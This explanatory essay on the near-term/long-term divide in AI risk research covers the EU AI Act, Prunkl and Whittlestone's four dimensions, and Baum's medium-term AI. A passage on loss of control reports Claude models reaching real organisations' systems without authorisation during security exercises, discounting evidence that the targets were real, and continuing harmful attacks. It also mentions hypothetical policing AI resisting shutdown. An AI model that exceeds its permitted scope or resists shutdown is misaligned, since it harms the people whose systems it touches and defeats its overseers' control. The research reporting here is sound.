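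A scenario set in 2040 illustrates the accumulative route with a catastrophe that no single AI system could have caused. Fabricated videos and personalised propaganda have made public debate nearly impossible. Automation has eliminated nearly 40 per cent of the jobs that existed before 2025, and governments of all kinds watch their citizens closely. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts off electricity on three continents. Markets crash, people who no longer trust any source of information cannot agree on what to do, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

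Kasirzadeh considered the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity, and answered that the modern world is far more connected. COVID-19 began in one region and soon disrupted economies everywhere. This answers only part of the objection, because economies recovered from the pandemic, and the hypothesis needs a collapse from which nobody can recover. Another objection is that so many interacting causes are impossible to track. Kasirzadeh took this as a reason to develop better monitoring and simulations, and left finding the dangerous thresholds to later work. The paper makes a good case that interacting causes could lead to an irrecoverable collapse, but it doesn't show how probable that is.

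The accumulative view would give futurists a reason to care about some present harms beyond their usefulness in recruiting researchers. Kasirzadeh accepts that not all social risks have existential implications, so the view would give priority to those that weaken whole societies, such as disinformation or insecure power grids. Some presentists will dislike that ranking. Software that wrongly flags black defendants as likely to reoffend is unjust whether or not it makes a collapse more likely, and people who came to the subject because of that injustice may not want its importance to depend on a scenario for 2040.

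### How long a decision has to last

The claims about laws, framings and technical methods all depend on present decisions lasting. Suppose, purely for illustration, that each year there is the same chance, h, that somebody undoes a decision. The decision survives one year with probability 1 − h. To last t years it must survive each of them, which has probability (1 − h)^t.

| Years | Survival if h is 5 per cent | Survival if h is 20 per cent |
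|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.77 | 0.33 |
| 10 | 0.60 | 0.11 |
| 30 | 0.21 | 0.001 |

People focused on long-term concerns care most about which rules and habits are in place when much more capable AI arrives, so t is the number of years until then. Researchers call forecasts of that date timelines. If the date is five years away instead of thirty, a decision with a 5 per cent yearly risk of being reversed is about 3.6 times as likely to last until then. A decision with a 20 per cent yearly risk is about 265 times as likely to last. Shorter timelines therefore strengthen the argument of Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh, especially for easily reversed decisions that would otherwise hardly matter.

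This also helps to explain why Andrew Ng, who thought human-level AI was very distant, saw no point in early work. The effects of almost any decision disappear over a long enough period. Someone who accepts the formula but expects such AI within a few years should conclude that early work does have a point.

Short timelines also have a drawback, since they leave less time for anything slow. A government agency that takes ten years to set up cannot help with a danger that arrives in five. Gradual harms also have less time to build up, so Kasirzadeh's accumulative route becomes less important as the argument from persistence becomes stronger. People in the long-term camp disagree about what this implies for research. One commenter agreed with *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research* (Vladimir_Nesov, 2025), a post on the AI Alignment Forum, arguing that superintelligence might still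 be far off even if an early form of AGI comes soon. Another replied that short timelines must devalue such research at least a little.

The assumption of a constant yearly risk is unrealistic. The risk to a law probably falls as it gains staff and people form habits around it, and jumps when a new technology appears or a government changes. No one knows the right value of h either. Suppose 5 and 20 per cent are equally likely. The chance that the decision survives thirty years is then the average of 0.21 and 0.001, or about 0.11. The average rate, 12.5 per cent, would give only about 0.02. Over long periods, nearly all the chance of survival comes from the possibility that the decision is durable. The same formula applies to bad decisions, which can also be durable.

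### The EU AI Act as a test

The EU AI Act is a useful case because the European Commission designed it around the uses of AI that worried people in 2021, shortly before a very different kind of system became popular. The Commission's April 2021 proposal classified AI by use. It would have banned a few uses and put strict requirements on high-risk ones, such as sorting job applications. Less risky uses would have faced transparency requirements or none at all.

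Gstrein and colleagues explain that a general-purpose model, such as the one behind ChatGPT, fits badly into this scheme because it has no particular purpose that would place it in one category or another. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. By January it had an estimated 100 million monthly users, and its popularity surprised European legislators.

The surprise could have been avoided, since OpenAI had published GPT-3, a language model with many uses, in 2020, the year before the proposal. Mozilla, the software foundation behind the Firefox browser, also complained in *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2022) that the original draft did not account for the special nature of general-purpose AI. This supports the half of Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh's argument that gets less attention, because the drafters were working on present problems and some contingency planning for more general systems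 would have helped them.

Legislators chose to extend what they had rather than start again. *The risks of risk-based AI regulation* (2023) reports that the Council, which represents the member states, proposed a new category of "general purpose AI", while the European Parliament proposed one of "foundation models". AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, objected that under one draft a provider could escape the high-risk rules simply by excluding all high-risk uses in its instructions, and called for a separate "general-risk" category. In the title of their draft *General Purpose AI systems in the AI Act* (2023), Boine and Rolnick compared the exercise to fitting a square peg into a round hole.

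The negotiators reached a compromise in December 2023 after a 36-hour session. They kept the scheme based on uses and added a separate chapter on general-purpose models, which the Act regulates by their capabilities. The main dates are in the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its research service updated in October 2026.

| Date | Stage |
|---|---|
| April 2021 | The Commission publishes its proposal |
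| July 2024 | The final Act appears, with the chapter on general-purpose models |
| February 2025 | The first bans take effect |
| August 2025 | Providers of general-purpose models must meet their new duties |
| Mid-2026 | An amendment postpones the high-risk rules and adds a ban |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission can enforce the duties on general-purpose models |
| 2 December 2026 | The added ban takes effect |
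| December 2027 | Rules for stand-alone high-risk systems are due to apply |
| August 2028 | Rules for high-risk AI inside regulated products are due to apply |

The AI Act's original structure has lasted well. In late 2026 the European Commission's *AI Act* page still described the law as a set of rules on "specific uses of AI", with the same pyramid of risk levels. The 2026 amendment was a chance to rethink that structure, but the legal scholar Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, judged the changes "more cosmetic than real" because they mostly moved deadlines. Raposo thinks the Act demanded too much of high-risk systems from the start, and so regards the structure's persistence as a fault.

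People concerned about more capable AI benefited from this inheritance. Because a law was already on its way, negotiators could add rules for powerful models to it. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, reported that since August the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and fine a provider up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million. Its AI Office sent the first formal requests for information on 24 August. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents such providers, reported in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that those whose models pose "systemic risk", the Act's term for dangers on a large scale, had to answer additional questions. A proposal about matters such as hiring software therefore became a law that gives officials powers over some of the most capable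 models in the world, which is roughly what one would expect from the argument from persistence.

The inherited categories also cause problems. The Act obliges providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to reduce dangers such as making biological weapons easier to develop. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) finds that this obligation does not seem to cover ESM3, an AI model for biology, because the text of the Act is ambiguous and the Commission's guidelines interpret it narrowly. Legislators had created the general-purpose category to fix a scheme based on uses, but within three years the new category was causing trouble with a specialised model. The guidelines are not binding, so the Commission could correct part of the problem without a new law.

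The survival of the 2021 structure is only weak evidence that such decisions last. In the earlier illustration, a decision has a 0.77 chance of surviving five years if the yearly risk is 5 per cent and a 0.33 chance if it is 20 per cent, so the structure's survival favours the lower risk by a little more than two to one. People also remember this case because the law passed. A fair test would include the AI bills of the same period that failed or that later governments repealed.

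It is also uncertain how much anyone decided in 2021. Gstrein and colleagues describe the final Act as mainly a product-safety law, and the EU has long regulated products this way. Kasirzadeh likewise traces the draft to an older style of regulation, in which officials score activities as high, medium or low risk and focus inspections accordingly. If the drafters were following a habit that began decades earlier, the case is good evidence of path dependence but weaker evidence that people in 2021 could have chosen a different approach.

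Finally, a law can stay in force without having much effect. A few days before the new powers began, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reported that the unit that evaluates models had 36 people. According to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (Gao, 2026), only eight member states had told the Commission by March 2026 which office would be their single point of contact, although the deadline was August 2025. Gao also reported that in July OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face. Brando Benifei, who had steered the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU learned of the break-in from a company blog post.

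The technical standards are also late. The Commission requested them from Europe's standards bodies in 2023, and the bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 before publishing one standard in October 2026. These standards could become the most durable part of the system, because the law presumes that companies that follow them are complying. The Commission has not yet requested standards for general-purpose models. It is too early to say whether the Act has changed how companies build advanced AI, which is the outcome the long-term camp cares about.

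### Whether early choices wash out

Sceptics can point to many early choices that had little lasting effect. The separate impact statement at NeurIPS lasted one year, and the AI methods of the 2000s lost their dominance within a decade. *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism* (Tarsney, 2022) examines a general version of this doubt. Even if the distant future is as important as Baum's ethical futurists believe, the effects of present actions on it may be nearly impossible to predict, in which case near-term considerations would still decide what to do.

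Part of the reply to Tarsney is that Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh's argument requires only a few choices to last, and only until much more capable AI arrives, which may be a matter of years. Tarsney's challenge concerns a far longer period. Arguing that a decision about present AI will affect that period also requires the ethical futurists' premise that advanced AI could redirect civilisation. People who doubt this premise can still agree that present decisions will matter for the next twenty years.

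A new technology may also make an early choice outdated, as ChatGPT did with the assumptions of 2021. The old structure survived then because it was easier to amend than to replace, but it might not survive a larger shock. After a serious AI disaster, for example, governments might set aside the existing rules and pass emergency laws, and the careful work of the 2020s would then have little effect.

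Predicting whether an effect will be good or bad is harder than predicting that it will last. A lasting effect is a reason to try to influence a decision only if people can tell which option will turn out better, and they often cannot. If Nature's editorial is right, for example, some people who warned about powerful machines to encourage caution helped to start a race.

One response is to favour decisions that later officials can correct. The drafters of the EU Act did this to some extent. They left many details vague so that others could adapt them as the technology changed, an approach that *Comparative Global AI Regulation* calls "adaptive legislation". The ban that took effect in December 2026, on systems that generate non-consensual sexual images or child sexual abuse material, is one correction that worked quickly. But officials can narrow vague wording as well as extend it, and the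 Commission's guidelines narrowed it in the case of ESM3.

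## Four dimensions behind the words near-term and long-term

Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh's argument concerns AI that already exists and effects that may last for decades, so it is hard to call the concern either near-term or long-term. Carina Prunkl, of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, and Jess Whittlestone, of Cambridge's Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, thought such ambiguities hid what researchers disagreed about. Their six-page paper, *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, split the distinction into four dimensions and tried to explain why researchers take different positions on them.

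### Inconsistent definitions

Prunkl and Whittlestone accepted that a large research field needs to be divided somehow, but objected that the meaning of the near-term/long-term division changed from author to author. In the papers they cite, Baum's futurists care about a type of machine, radically transformative AI, while Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh care about which present decisions will still have effects later, whatever the type of machine. Parson and colleagues divide research by both time horizon and scale. A reader of the phrase "long-term AI risk" therefore cannot tell whether the technology is distant, the damage lasts for centuries, or the risk is very large.

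The Montreal AI Ethics Institute's *Research summary* (2020), a favorable account from the ethics side of the field, repeats the paper's description of the two terms. Near-term issues are fairly well understood, have concrete examples and relate to recent progress in machine learning. Long-term issues might arise far in the future from much more advanced AI, but they also include long-term impacts on international security, race relations and power. Biased sentencing software fits both descriptions, since it is well documented and may affect race relations for a long time.

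### The four dimensions

Prunkl and Whittlestone found four different choices behind the two words.

| Dimension | One end | The other end |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | Current AI systems | Much more advanced AI |
| Impacts | Immediate effects on society | Effects much further into the future |
| Certainty | Issues that are fairly certain and well understood | Issues that are uncertain and speculative |
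| Extremity | Impacts of every size | Only impacts that may be very large |

Each dimension is a spectrum. AI could improve in many ways before it reaches general intelligence, and an effect can last for a month or a generation. A researcher might study systems slightly better than today's and their consequences over twenty years. Neither "near-term" nor "long-term" describes that work well.

Capabilities and impacts both involve time, because more advanced AI will come later and some effects take longer to appear or to fade. "Long-term" could refer to either. Certainty and extremity are not tied to a period, since a catastrophe could happen tomorrow and the effect of a system already in use can be very uncertain. Prunkl and Whittlestone therefore treated these two as motives for choosing a topic. The largest effects people fear from AI, such as human extinction, also have the least direct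 evidence. Researchers who want good evidence will mostly study current systems, while those who want to prevent the worst outcomes will mostly study advanced ones, though neither group set out to choose a period. Prunkl and Whittlestone suggested that this tension between certainty and extremity may be a central cause of the divide.

The paper acknowledges that the dimensions are not fully independent. In a 2020 commentary, Michael Aird, then a researcher at the existential-risk strategy group Convergence Analysis, wrote that he suspected capabilities and impacts were more closely related than the paper suggested.

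### The grid and its neglected corner

Plotting capabilities against impacts gives a grid with four corners. The table below fills them with examples.

| | Immediate impacts | Lasting impacts |
|---|---|---|
| **Current AI** | Software that wrongly scores defendants as dangerous | Inequality that current systems make permanent, or new norms about privacy |
| **Much more advanced AI** | A sudden wave of job losses after the release of a new system | Extinction, or a permanent change in who holds power |

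The AI Now Institute in New York, which Crawford co-founded, belongs near the corner for current AI and immediate impacts. The Centre for the Governance of AI, then at Oxford, belongs near the opposite corner, because its research agenda, written by Allan Dafoe, focuses on extreme risks from advanced AI. Prunkl and Whittlestone placed their own research away from both, in the areas they thought others were ignoring.

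They were most concerned about modest AI that has lasting effects. If "near-term" covers both current systems and immediate effects, this combination has no name, and researchers may not notice that nobody is studying it. The paper asks, for example, how injustices perpetuated by current algorithms could have irreversible consequences for inequality, and what will happen in the longer run as data-intensive applications change people's expectations of privacy.

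### Beliefs that drive priorities

The dimensions describe what researchers work on. Prunkl and Whittlestone explained why researchers choose that work by pointing to researchers' beliefs, which they divided into normative beliefs about what matters morally and empirical beliefs about how things are.

One normative question is whether people owe more to those alive today than to future generations. Another is whether to give priority to the worst off. Prunkl and Whittlestone thought that someone who prioritizes the worst off is likely to work on fairness or social justice, regardless of how they weigh certainty against extremity.

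Aird doubted that this had to follow. Someone who wants to help the worst off could still work on preventing extinction if they also believed, for instance, that future people count as much as present ones, that an early death is worse than the injustices social reform could relieve, and that some work on existential risk might prevent a future in which many people suffer terribly. Prunkl and Whittlestone had said only that it was "likely", so Aird's point limits what one can infer from a moral belief but doesn't refute them.

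Their empirical questions include how fast AI will progress, how severe each problem is, and whether anyone can forecast the future or influence it. Someone who expects sudden progress within a few years has an urgent reason to prepare for advanced AI, while someone who expects slow progress can deal with today's problems first. Ng's remark about overpopulation on Mars is an empirical claim of this kind. *Why They Disagree* (2025), which breaks opinions about AI risk into chains of belief, found two speakers who reasoned in much the same way. They thought that if the danger is centuries away, present actions probably won't affect it and later generations will be better placed to act.

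The paper ends with three recommendations:

- Researchers should be specific when they use "near-term" or "long-term", and above all should separate how soon the impacts come from how advanced the AI is.
- They should state the beliefs behind their projects. Dafoe's preface does this by announcing its focus on extreme risks, though Prunkl and Whittlestone thought he could have explained his reasons further. They also praised Parson and colleagues for saying that they chose the intermediate range because their expertise was most useful there and it received less attention.
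- They should try to understand the motives of people with other priorities, perhaps through workshops and conferences that debate the fundamental disagreements.

Prunkl and Whittlestone hoped that describing research along these four dimensions would make collaboration easier, produce more coherent research agendas and reveal neglected topics. The Montreal reviewers appreciated having concrete language to discuss one another's work.

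The old usage still survived. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* points out that Aidan Gomez, who runs the AI company Cohere, used "existential threats", "doomsday scenarios" and "long-term risks" interchangeably at the 2023 AI Safety Summit in Britain, and contrasted them with immediate, tangible risks. Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2023), in *Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural*, found both time labels inaccurate, because bias and discrimination will be around for the foreseeable future and failures to control AI might do significant harm within a decade. The labels can also offend, because "near-term" may suggest that one researcher is short-sighted and "long-term" that another is far-sighted. The phrase "harms from current systems" is longer but avoids both problems.

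### Four issues in 2020 and in 2026

An issue can move along the dimensions even if nobody's moral views change. The placements below are rough, and reasonable readers would dispute some of them.

| Issue | Reader in | Capabilities | Impacts | Certainty | Extremity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biased predictive policing | 2020 | Current | Immediate, perhaps lasting | High | Severe for those affected, limited in scale |
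| | Late 2026 | Current | Immediate, perhaps lasting | High | As in 2020, but greater if police rely on more capable systems |
| Changing privacy norms | 2020 | Current | Gradual, over decades | High for the change, low for its consequences | Broad, and severe under repressive governments |
| | Late 2026 | Current | Partly visible, duration unknown | Much as in 2020 | Much as in 2020 |
| Job loss | 2020 | Somewhat more advanced | Over years or decades | Disputed | Large |
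| | Late 2026 | Current, or slightly more advanced | Within years | High for what AI can do, lower for employment | Large |
| Loss of control over AI agents | 2020 | Much more advanced | Distant, possibly permanent | Speculative | Up to extinction |
| | Late 2026 | Current for small cases | Immediate for small cases | Documented for small cases, speculative for a catastrophe | Limited so far, possibly up to extinction |

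Predictive policing is the example that changes least between the near term and the long term. Predictive policing programs use police records to forecast where crimes will happen or who will commit them, and they can reproduce the bias in those records. Clarke and Whittlestone (2022) added in *A Survey of the Potential Long-term Impacts of AI* that these programs aim to reduce reported crime rather than actual crime. They imagined far more capable systems with the same aim, which would hide police failures, suppress complaints and eventually resist attempts to shut them down. The same topic can extend along the whole capabilities dimension.

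Predictions about a single issue can be firm or doubtful, as changing privacy norms show. Pew Research Center once asked experts whether there would be a widely accepted system for protecting privacy by 2025. Many on both sides agreed that living in public online was already the new default, but they disagreed about whether this would help people settle on acceptable rules or erode privacy altogether. In late 2026, it was still unclear whether these habits would last for a century.

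Job loss never fitted the old division well, since even Ng expected it soon. In 2022, Clarke and Whittlestone thought progress in language models could automate a large amount of knowledge work, possibly causing widespread unemployment. AI agents can now work on a single task for a day or more, as the incidents described next show, but it is less certain how many jobs employers will cut as a result.

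The biggest change concerns loss of control. Clarke and Whittlestone could still write that when AI systems pursued the wrong objective, the failures looked like "amusing anecdotes". In September 2026 Anthropic published *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, which describes four cases in which its Claude models gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. All four happened during security exercises in which a model had to retrieve secret data from a fictional target. The model was told it had no internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the internet. Each run lasted roughly 10 to 34 hours.

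Anthropic first described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models kept writing that everything they saw was simulated. After a longer investigation, it concluded that the models had also behaved badly in two ways. They tended to misread or disregard evidence that the systems were real, which Anthropic calls biased reasoning, and they were willing to do harm to finish a task, which it calls recklessness. The most worrying case involved Claude Mythos 5. Investigators restarted it from points in its record with clearer evidence that its surroundings were real. It became more willing to admit that it might do real harm, but it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Another model realised that its target was real and broke off the attack, but in reruns it usually continued.

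The company then simulated the situation. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80 percent of runs, and two newer models did so in about 30 percent. Researchers can now measure a tendency that they could only reason about in 2020, although behaviour in a simulation may be a poor guide to behaviour outside one. In separate tests by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, Mythos 5 went beyond the intended scope in nine of 43 runs, in ways that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The institute had deliberately allowed internet access.

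These cases are still far from the catastrophe that people feared in 2020. In the four incidents, Anthropic found no sign that the models pursued goals beyond their exercise, worked together or hid what they had done. It searched about 481 million records and found no other case as serious. The models were running without the usual safeguards, on tasks that told them to attack something. Predicting a permanent loss of human control from these cases still requires an argument about what more capable systems would do. Prunkl and Whittlestone's dimensions are useful here because they let someone accept that small failures of control are certain while doubting the extreme version. It no longer makes sense to call the whole subject "long-term" or "speculative".

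### How long an effect must last

Aird thought the paper probably valuable but found its examples of lasting effects unconvincing. He could not see how injustices from current algorithms, or changes in privacy norms, would have very long-lasting consequences. People concerned with the long-term future, he wrote, use the phrase to mean at least centuries and perhaps millions of years, but Prunkl and Whittlestone may have meant anything from decades to a century or two. If so, he would not worry much about researchers neglecting their questions. He also thought it possible, though unlikely, that some mechanism could make the effects last, and he was open to hearing about one.

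The arithmetic supports Aird. A change with a 1 percent chance of being reversed each year has a 37 percent chance of lasting a century, but about a 0.004 percent chance of lasting a thousand years.

In a later paper, Whittlestone and Clarke offer a partial mechanism. They count an impact as long-term if people still feel it in the far future, which they say begins after roughly 100 years. Companies with more data, computing power and talent can build better products and win more customers, which brings them still more of these resources. If rich people keep gaining from AI while poor people lack access and suffer more of the harm, the cycle becomes harder to break. In an extreme case, a small group could use AI surveillance to suppress opposition, or build its values into powerful systems that, unlike people, can reliably pursue the same goals for a very long time.

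That last possibility might last long enough to satisfy Aird, but it requires AI far more advanced than the scoring software of 2020. It belongs in a different part of the grid from the one Prunkl and Whittlestone wanted to fill. The University of Cambridge's *Why the AI impacts ecosystem must move beyond ‘near-term’ and ‘long-term’* likewise suggests that algorithmic bias, unemployment and the concentration of power in technology companies could together lock in extreme inequality, but it does not estimate how likely this is or how much current systems would contribute. Clarke and Whittlestone recognise that some apparent influences on the future make no lasting difference. If Edison had not invented the light bulb, someone else would probably have done so soon afterwards.

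The paper's account of underlying beliefs explains this disagreement well. Aird disagrees with Prunkl and Whittlestone on an empirical question, whether such a mechanism exists, and perhaps on a normative one, whether an effect that lasts a century is important enough to study. But Prunkl and Whittlestone could have prevented some of the confusion by following their own first recommendation. They never say how many years their impacts dimension covers, so "long-term" is as ambiguous there as it was before. The neglected corner remains a good subject for people who care about the next hundred years, but Prunkl and Whittlestone have not yet shown that it contains much for people who care about the next million.

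### Power, funding and whose harms count

Other critics think that the divide was never mainly about time. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter that called for a pause of at least six months in training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4. The letter cited "Stochastic Parrots", a paper on the dangers of large language models, and several of the paper's authors objected. One of them, Margaret Mitchell, said in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* that the letter put forward priorities that benefited the institute's supporters. "Ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have," she said. The article noted that the Musk Foundation was a major donor to the institute. *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, published by DAIR, the research institute that Timnit Gebru founded, traced the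 harms to the people and corporations that deploy automated systems.

Part of this is a normative disagreement of the kind Prunkl and Whittlestone describe. Bristow and colleagues found that research on extinction mainly reflects concern for the greatest number of people, including future people, while research on present harms prioritizes equality or the worst off. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) describes the contrast as one between control and justice.

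However, the four dimensions leave out who is harmed. Two faults in medical software could harm the same number of patients, equally badly and equally soon, but one might affect patients at random and the other mostly black patients. The faults would have the same position on all four dimensions, yet many researchers would consider the second worse because it adds to an existing injustice. Prunkl and Whittlestone mention such convictions as a reason for choosing a topic, but their dimensions don't capture them. A fifth dimension, for how evenly a harm falls across society, would fix this.

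Funding is harder to fit into the four dimensions because it is not a belief. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, describe the divide as a continuing struggle over scarce resources such as attention and money. Prunkl and Whittlestone explain researchers' priorities by the researchers' own beliefs, but researchers also need salaries, and a foundation can decide who gets one based on its beliefs. Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025), in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, a position paper from the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, report that Open Philanthropy has directed $336 million to AI safety research focused on alignment. They add that its fellowship programme placed a fellow with Senator Martin Heinrich in 2022, and that Heinrich later became one of four senators leading the US Senate's work on AI policy.

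Loi and colleagues give no comparable total for research on present harms, so the $336 million does not show how large the imbalance is. The fellowship shows that the fellow had access to a senator, but not what the fellow persuaded the senator to do. Bristow and colleagues note that some people on the other side deny that there is any imbalance. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) takes the middle view that money contributes to the divide, but that explaining the divide by money alone would be simplistic. If so, the paper's third recommendation is of limited use, because researchers who understand one another's motives may become less hostile but will still compete for whatever funds they have in common.

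Loi and colleagues argue that longtermists, who hold that effects on the far future should dominate decisions, use a method of calculation "designed to override" concern for present harms. The method multiplies the probability of an outcome by its size. Suppose a project has a one in a million chance of preventing human extinction. If only the 8 billion people alive today count, it saves 8,000 lives on average. If 100 trillion future people also count, it saves about 100 million, and so beats a project that is certain to save a million people now. With enough future people, extremity always outweighs certainty, however weak the evidence. Prunkl and Whittlestone saw a tension between the two, but it hardly exists for someone who calculates this way.

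This is a serious objection to one kind of long-term reasoning, and better mutual understanding would not remove it. But it doesn't apply to everyone who worries about advanced AI. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh warn against assuming that all safety researchers are committed longtermists, and people who expect dangerous AI within their own lifetimes don't need to count future generations to justify their concern. A 1 percent chance of killing everyone now alive amounts to 80 million expected deaths. Loi and colleagues accept that future people matter and say they take long-term risks seriously, but they object to the calculation, especially when the probabilities are only experts' guesses.

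Few researchers have had this argument in their papers. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh collected 3,555 papers on AI ethics and AI safety, up to July 2025, and had a language model score how far each engaged with the other field and combined the two fields' ideas. They classed 95.4 percent as disengaged. Many of these may be specialised, since a paper on measuring bias in hiring doesn't need to discuss superintelligence. Of the remaining 163 papers, 59 tried to connect the fields' problems while acknowledging disagreement, 72 mostly kept to separate agendas, and 32 attacked the other side. Ethics papers were more likely to attack, and safety papers were more likely to take the other two approaches. This would make sense if ethics researchers feel they have less money and influence, although their motives can't be determined from scores of their papers' text.

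## Medium-term AI as a subject for both camps

Parson and colleagues at the UCLA School of Law, and later Baum, used "medium-term AI" to mean AI that is more capable or more widely used than present AI but falls short of human-level artificial general intelligence (AGI), and that people still largely control. Few researchers studied such systems in the late 2010s. Parson and colleagues built a research project around them, and a year later Baum suggested that they might also give presentists and futurists something to work on together.

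### The gap between two clusters of research

Parson and colleagues described two clusters, the larger of which dealt with near-term concerns. Lawyers asked who is liable when an autonomous vehicle causes an accident, and others studied bias, privacy and unexplained decisions. Existential risk attracted fewer scholars but much more press coverage. Parson and colleagues attributed this partly to people approaching AI with the interests and methods they already had.

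Neither of the usual research methods suits medium-term AI. Researchers can study present systems by observing what they do. They can study a superintelligence by stipulating its properties and deducing what follows, on the assumption that such a machine would overwhelm any political or social circumstances. Medium-term effects have not happened yet and depend heavily on how people and governments respond. Parson and colleagues nevertheless thought the medium term might matter most, given how likely and how large the disruptions are and how much people can influence them by preparing.

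Parson and colleagues set the lower boundary of medium-term AI by looking at who makes decisions now. Present AI mostly helps with, or takes over, decisions that a person or organisation, such as a pharmacist, a stockbroker or a court, already makes. Parson and colleagues saw no reason for this to last, because it reflects what is easiest to sell at the moment. Medium-term AI begins when systems act on a greater scale or scope than any current actor's decisions. A system might do a familiar job so widely that the people who used to decide lose their power. It might bring outcomes that nobody now controls, such as those of a market, under deliberate control. Or it might do something that nobody does now.

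One of Parson and colleagues' examples is AI that coordinates economic activity on a larger scale than any company does today. If a single system set production and prices for hundreds of nominally independent firms, there might be no agreement between the firms to which competition law could apply. Another example is AI that influences people. They saw the targeted political messages of 2016 as an early sign of much stronger tools, which might help someone concentrate power but might also help people live more healthily. They did not presume that medium-term effects would be mostly harmful, and they expected the first effects of commercial AI to be mainly beneficial because customers buy it voluntarily.

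The upper boundary of medium-term AI is human control. People still decide to a substantial degree how to develop and use the technology, and it does not direct itself. Parson and colleagues acknowledged that the extent of control may be ambiguous in some cases. Baum questioned both boundaries because present AI arguably already operates on a large scale and people might keep control of AGI.

The upper boundary has since become harder to apply. In September 2026 the United Nations' Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a group of 40 experts, doubted in *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* that people can reliably keep even today's AI agents under control. An agent that does an ordinary job for an existing company is near-term AI by Parson's lower boundary. If it escapes control, it passes the upper boundary without ever having been medium-term AI.

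Because medium-term AI had no record of effects to study, Parson and colleagues proposed starting with the people who develop, train and deploy AI. Researchers would ask what these people want, what they know and how they react to rivals. This gives speculation about the systems of the 2030s some basis, since many of the companies and governments likely to build them already existed in 2019. The approach works less well if the most important actor turns out to be a company that had not been founded by then.

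### Baum's definitions and his hypothesis

*Medium-Term Artificial Intelligence and Society* lists six ways to separate the near term from the long term, and the medium term lies somewhere between the two ends of each. Some of the six overlap with the dimensions that Prunkl and Whittlestone described at about the same time.

| Basis of the definition | Near-term AI | Long-term AI |
|---|---|---|
| Dates | The years just ahead | The most distant years |
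| Feasibility | Already feasible | Hardest to achieve |
| Certainty | People clearly can build it | Most speculative |
| Capability | Least capable | Most capable |
| Impacts | Arguably the mildest | Most extreme |
| Urgency | Arguably the most urgent | Least urgent |

Baum wrote "arguably" because the ranking depends on which effects one counts. Near-term AI has the mildest impacts if each generation of AI is judged by its effects on the society of its own time. Someone who also counts the lasting effects of today's systems would rate their impacts higher, and someone who cares only about people now alive might rate them highest of all.

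Baum then used different criteria to define near-term and long-term AI, to fit what each camp cares about. Presentists such as Ng emphasise what is feasible, so Baum defined near-term AI as AI that already exists or that developers have a clear path to building without a major research breakthrough. Futurists emphasise what a machine could do, so he defined long-term AI as AI with at least human-level general intelligence. Medium-term AI is everything between the two.

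Under these definitions, the three terms need not follow one another neatly in time. The American B-52H bomber dates from the 1960s, and the air force planned to fly it through the 2050s. If the air force installed present algorithms in it and never replaced them, they would still be near-term AI in 2055. There is a precedent for keeping old technology this long, since American nuclear forces were using floppy disks from the 1970s as late as 2016. AGI might also arrive early. Baum noted that the earliest dates in surveys of AI researchers might fall within the near term, which would leave hardly any medium term.

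The medium-term AI hypothesis holds that there is an intermediate period in which AI and the social issues around it are important from both the presentist and the futurist perspective. It can be read as an empirical claim that people in both camps already consider this period important, or would after thinking about it, or as a normative claim that they should, given their values.

Baum considered the empirical version more important, because the purpose was to end a quarrel between particular people. But he surveyed neither camp. He drew each camp's perspective from its members' publications, worked out which features of AI that camp should care about, and asked whether medium-term AI was likely to have them. This method can show that a presentist has a reason to be interested, but not that Ng or Crawford would be.

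Baum's clearest example of a shared interest is autonomous weapons, which use AI to select and fire at targets. Presentists already argued about whether such weapons could tell soldiers from civilians. Baum thought near-term AI could not do this adequately but medium-term AI perhaps could, which gave presentists in that debate a reason to look further ahead. The same weapons could also contribute to an arms race that affects how countries later build AGI, which is a futurist concern.

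### The dead zone

Baum drew the hypothesis as two curves. Presentists' interest falls as AI becomes more distant and less certain, while futurists' interest rises as AGI comes closer. The hypothesis holds if the curves overlap at a high enough level. Otherwise there is a "dead zone" in the middle, too obscure for presentists and too insignificant for futurists. Baum made the curves roughly exponential but said he had no particular basis for the shape.

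As an invented example of these curves, suppose presentists' interest halves with every ten years into the future, and futurists' interest halves with every ten years before the arrival of AGI. If people stop paying attention when their interest falls below a quarter of its full strength, presentists pay attention to the next 20 years and futurists to the last 20 years before AGI.

| Years until AGI | Presentists care about | Futurists care about | Result |
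|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Years 0 to 10 | Years 0 to 10 | Both care about the whole period |
| 30 | Years 0 to 20 | Years 10 to 30 | Both care about years 10 to 20 |
| 60 | Years 0 to 20 | Years 40 to 60 | Nobody cares about years 20 to 40 |

On these numbers, the dead zone appears if AGI is more than 40 years away. Baum made the same point with a more extreme case, writing that presentists are unlikely to take an interest if AGI is 500 years away.

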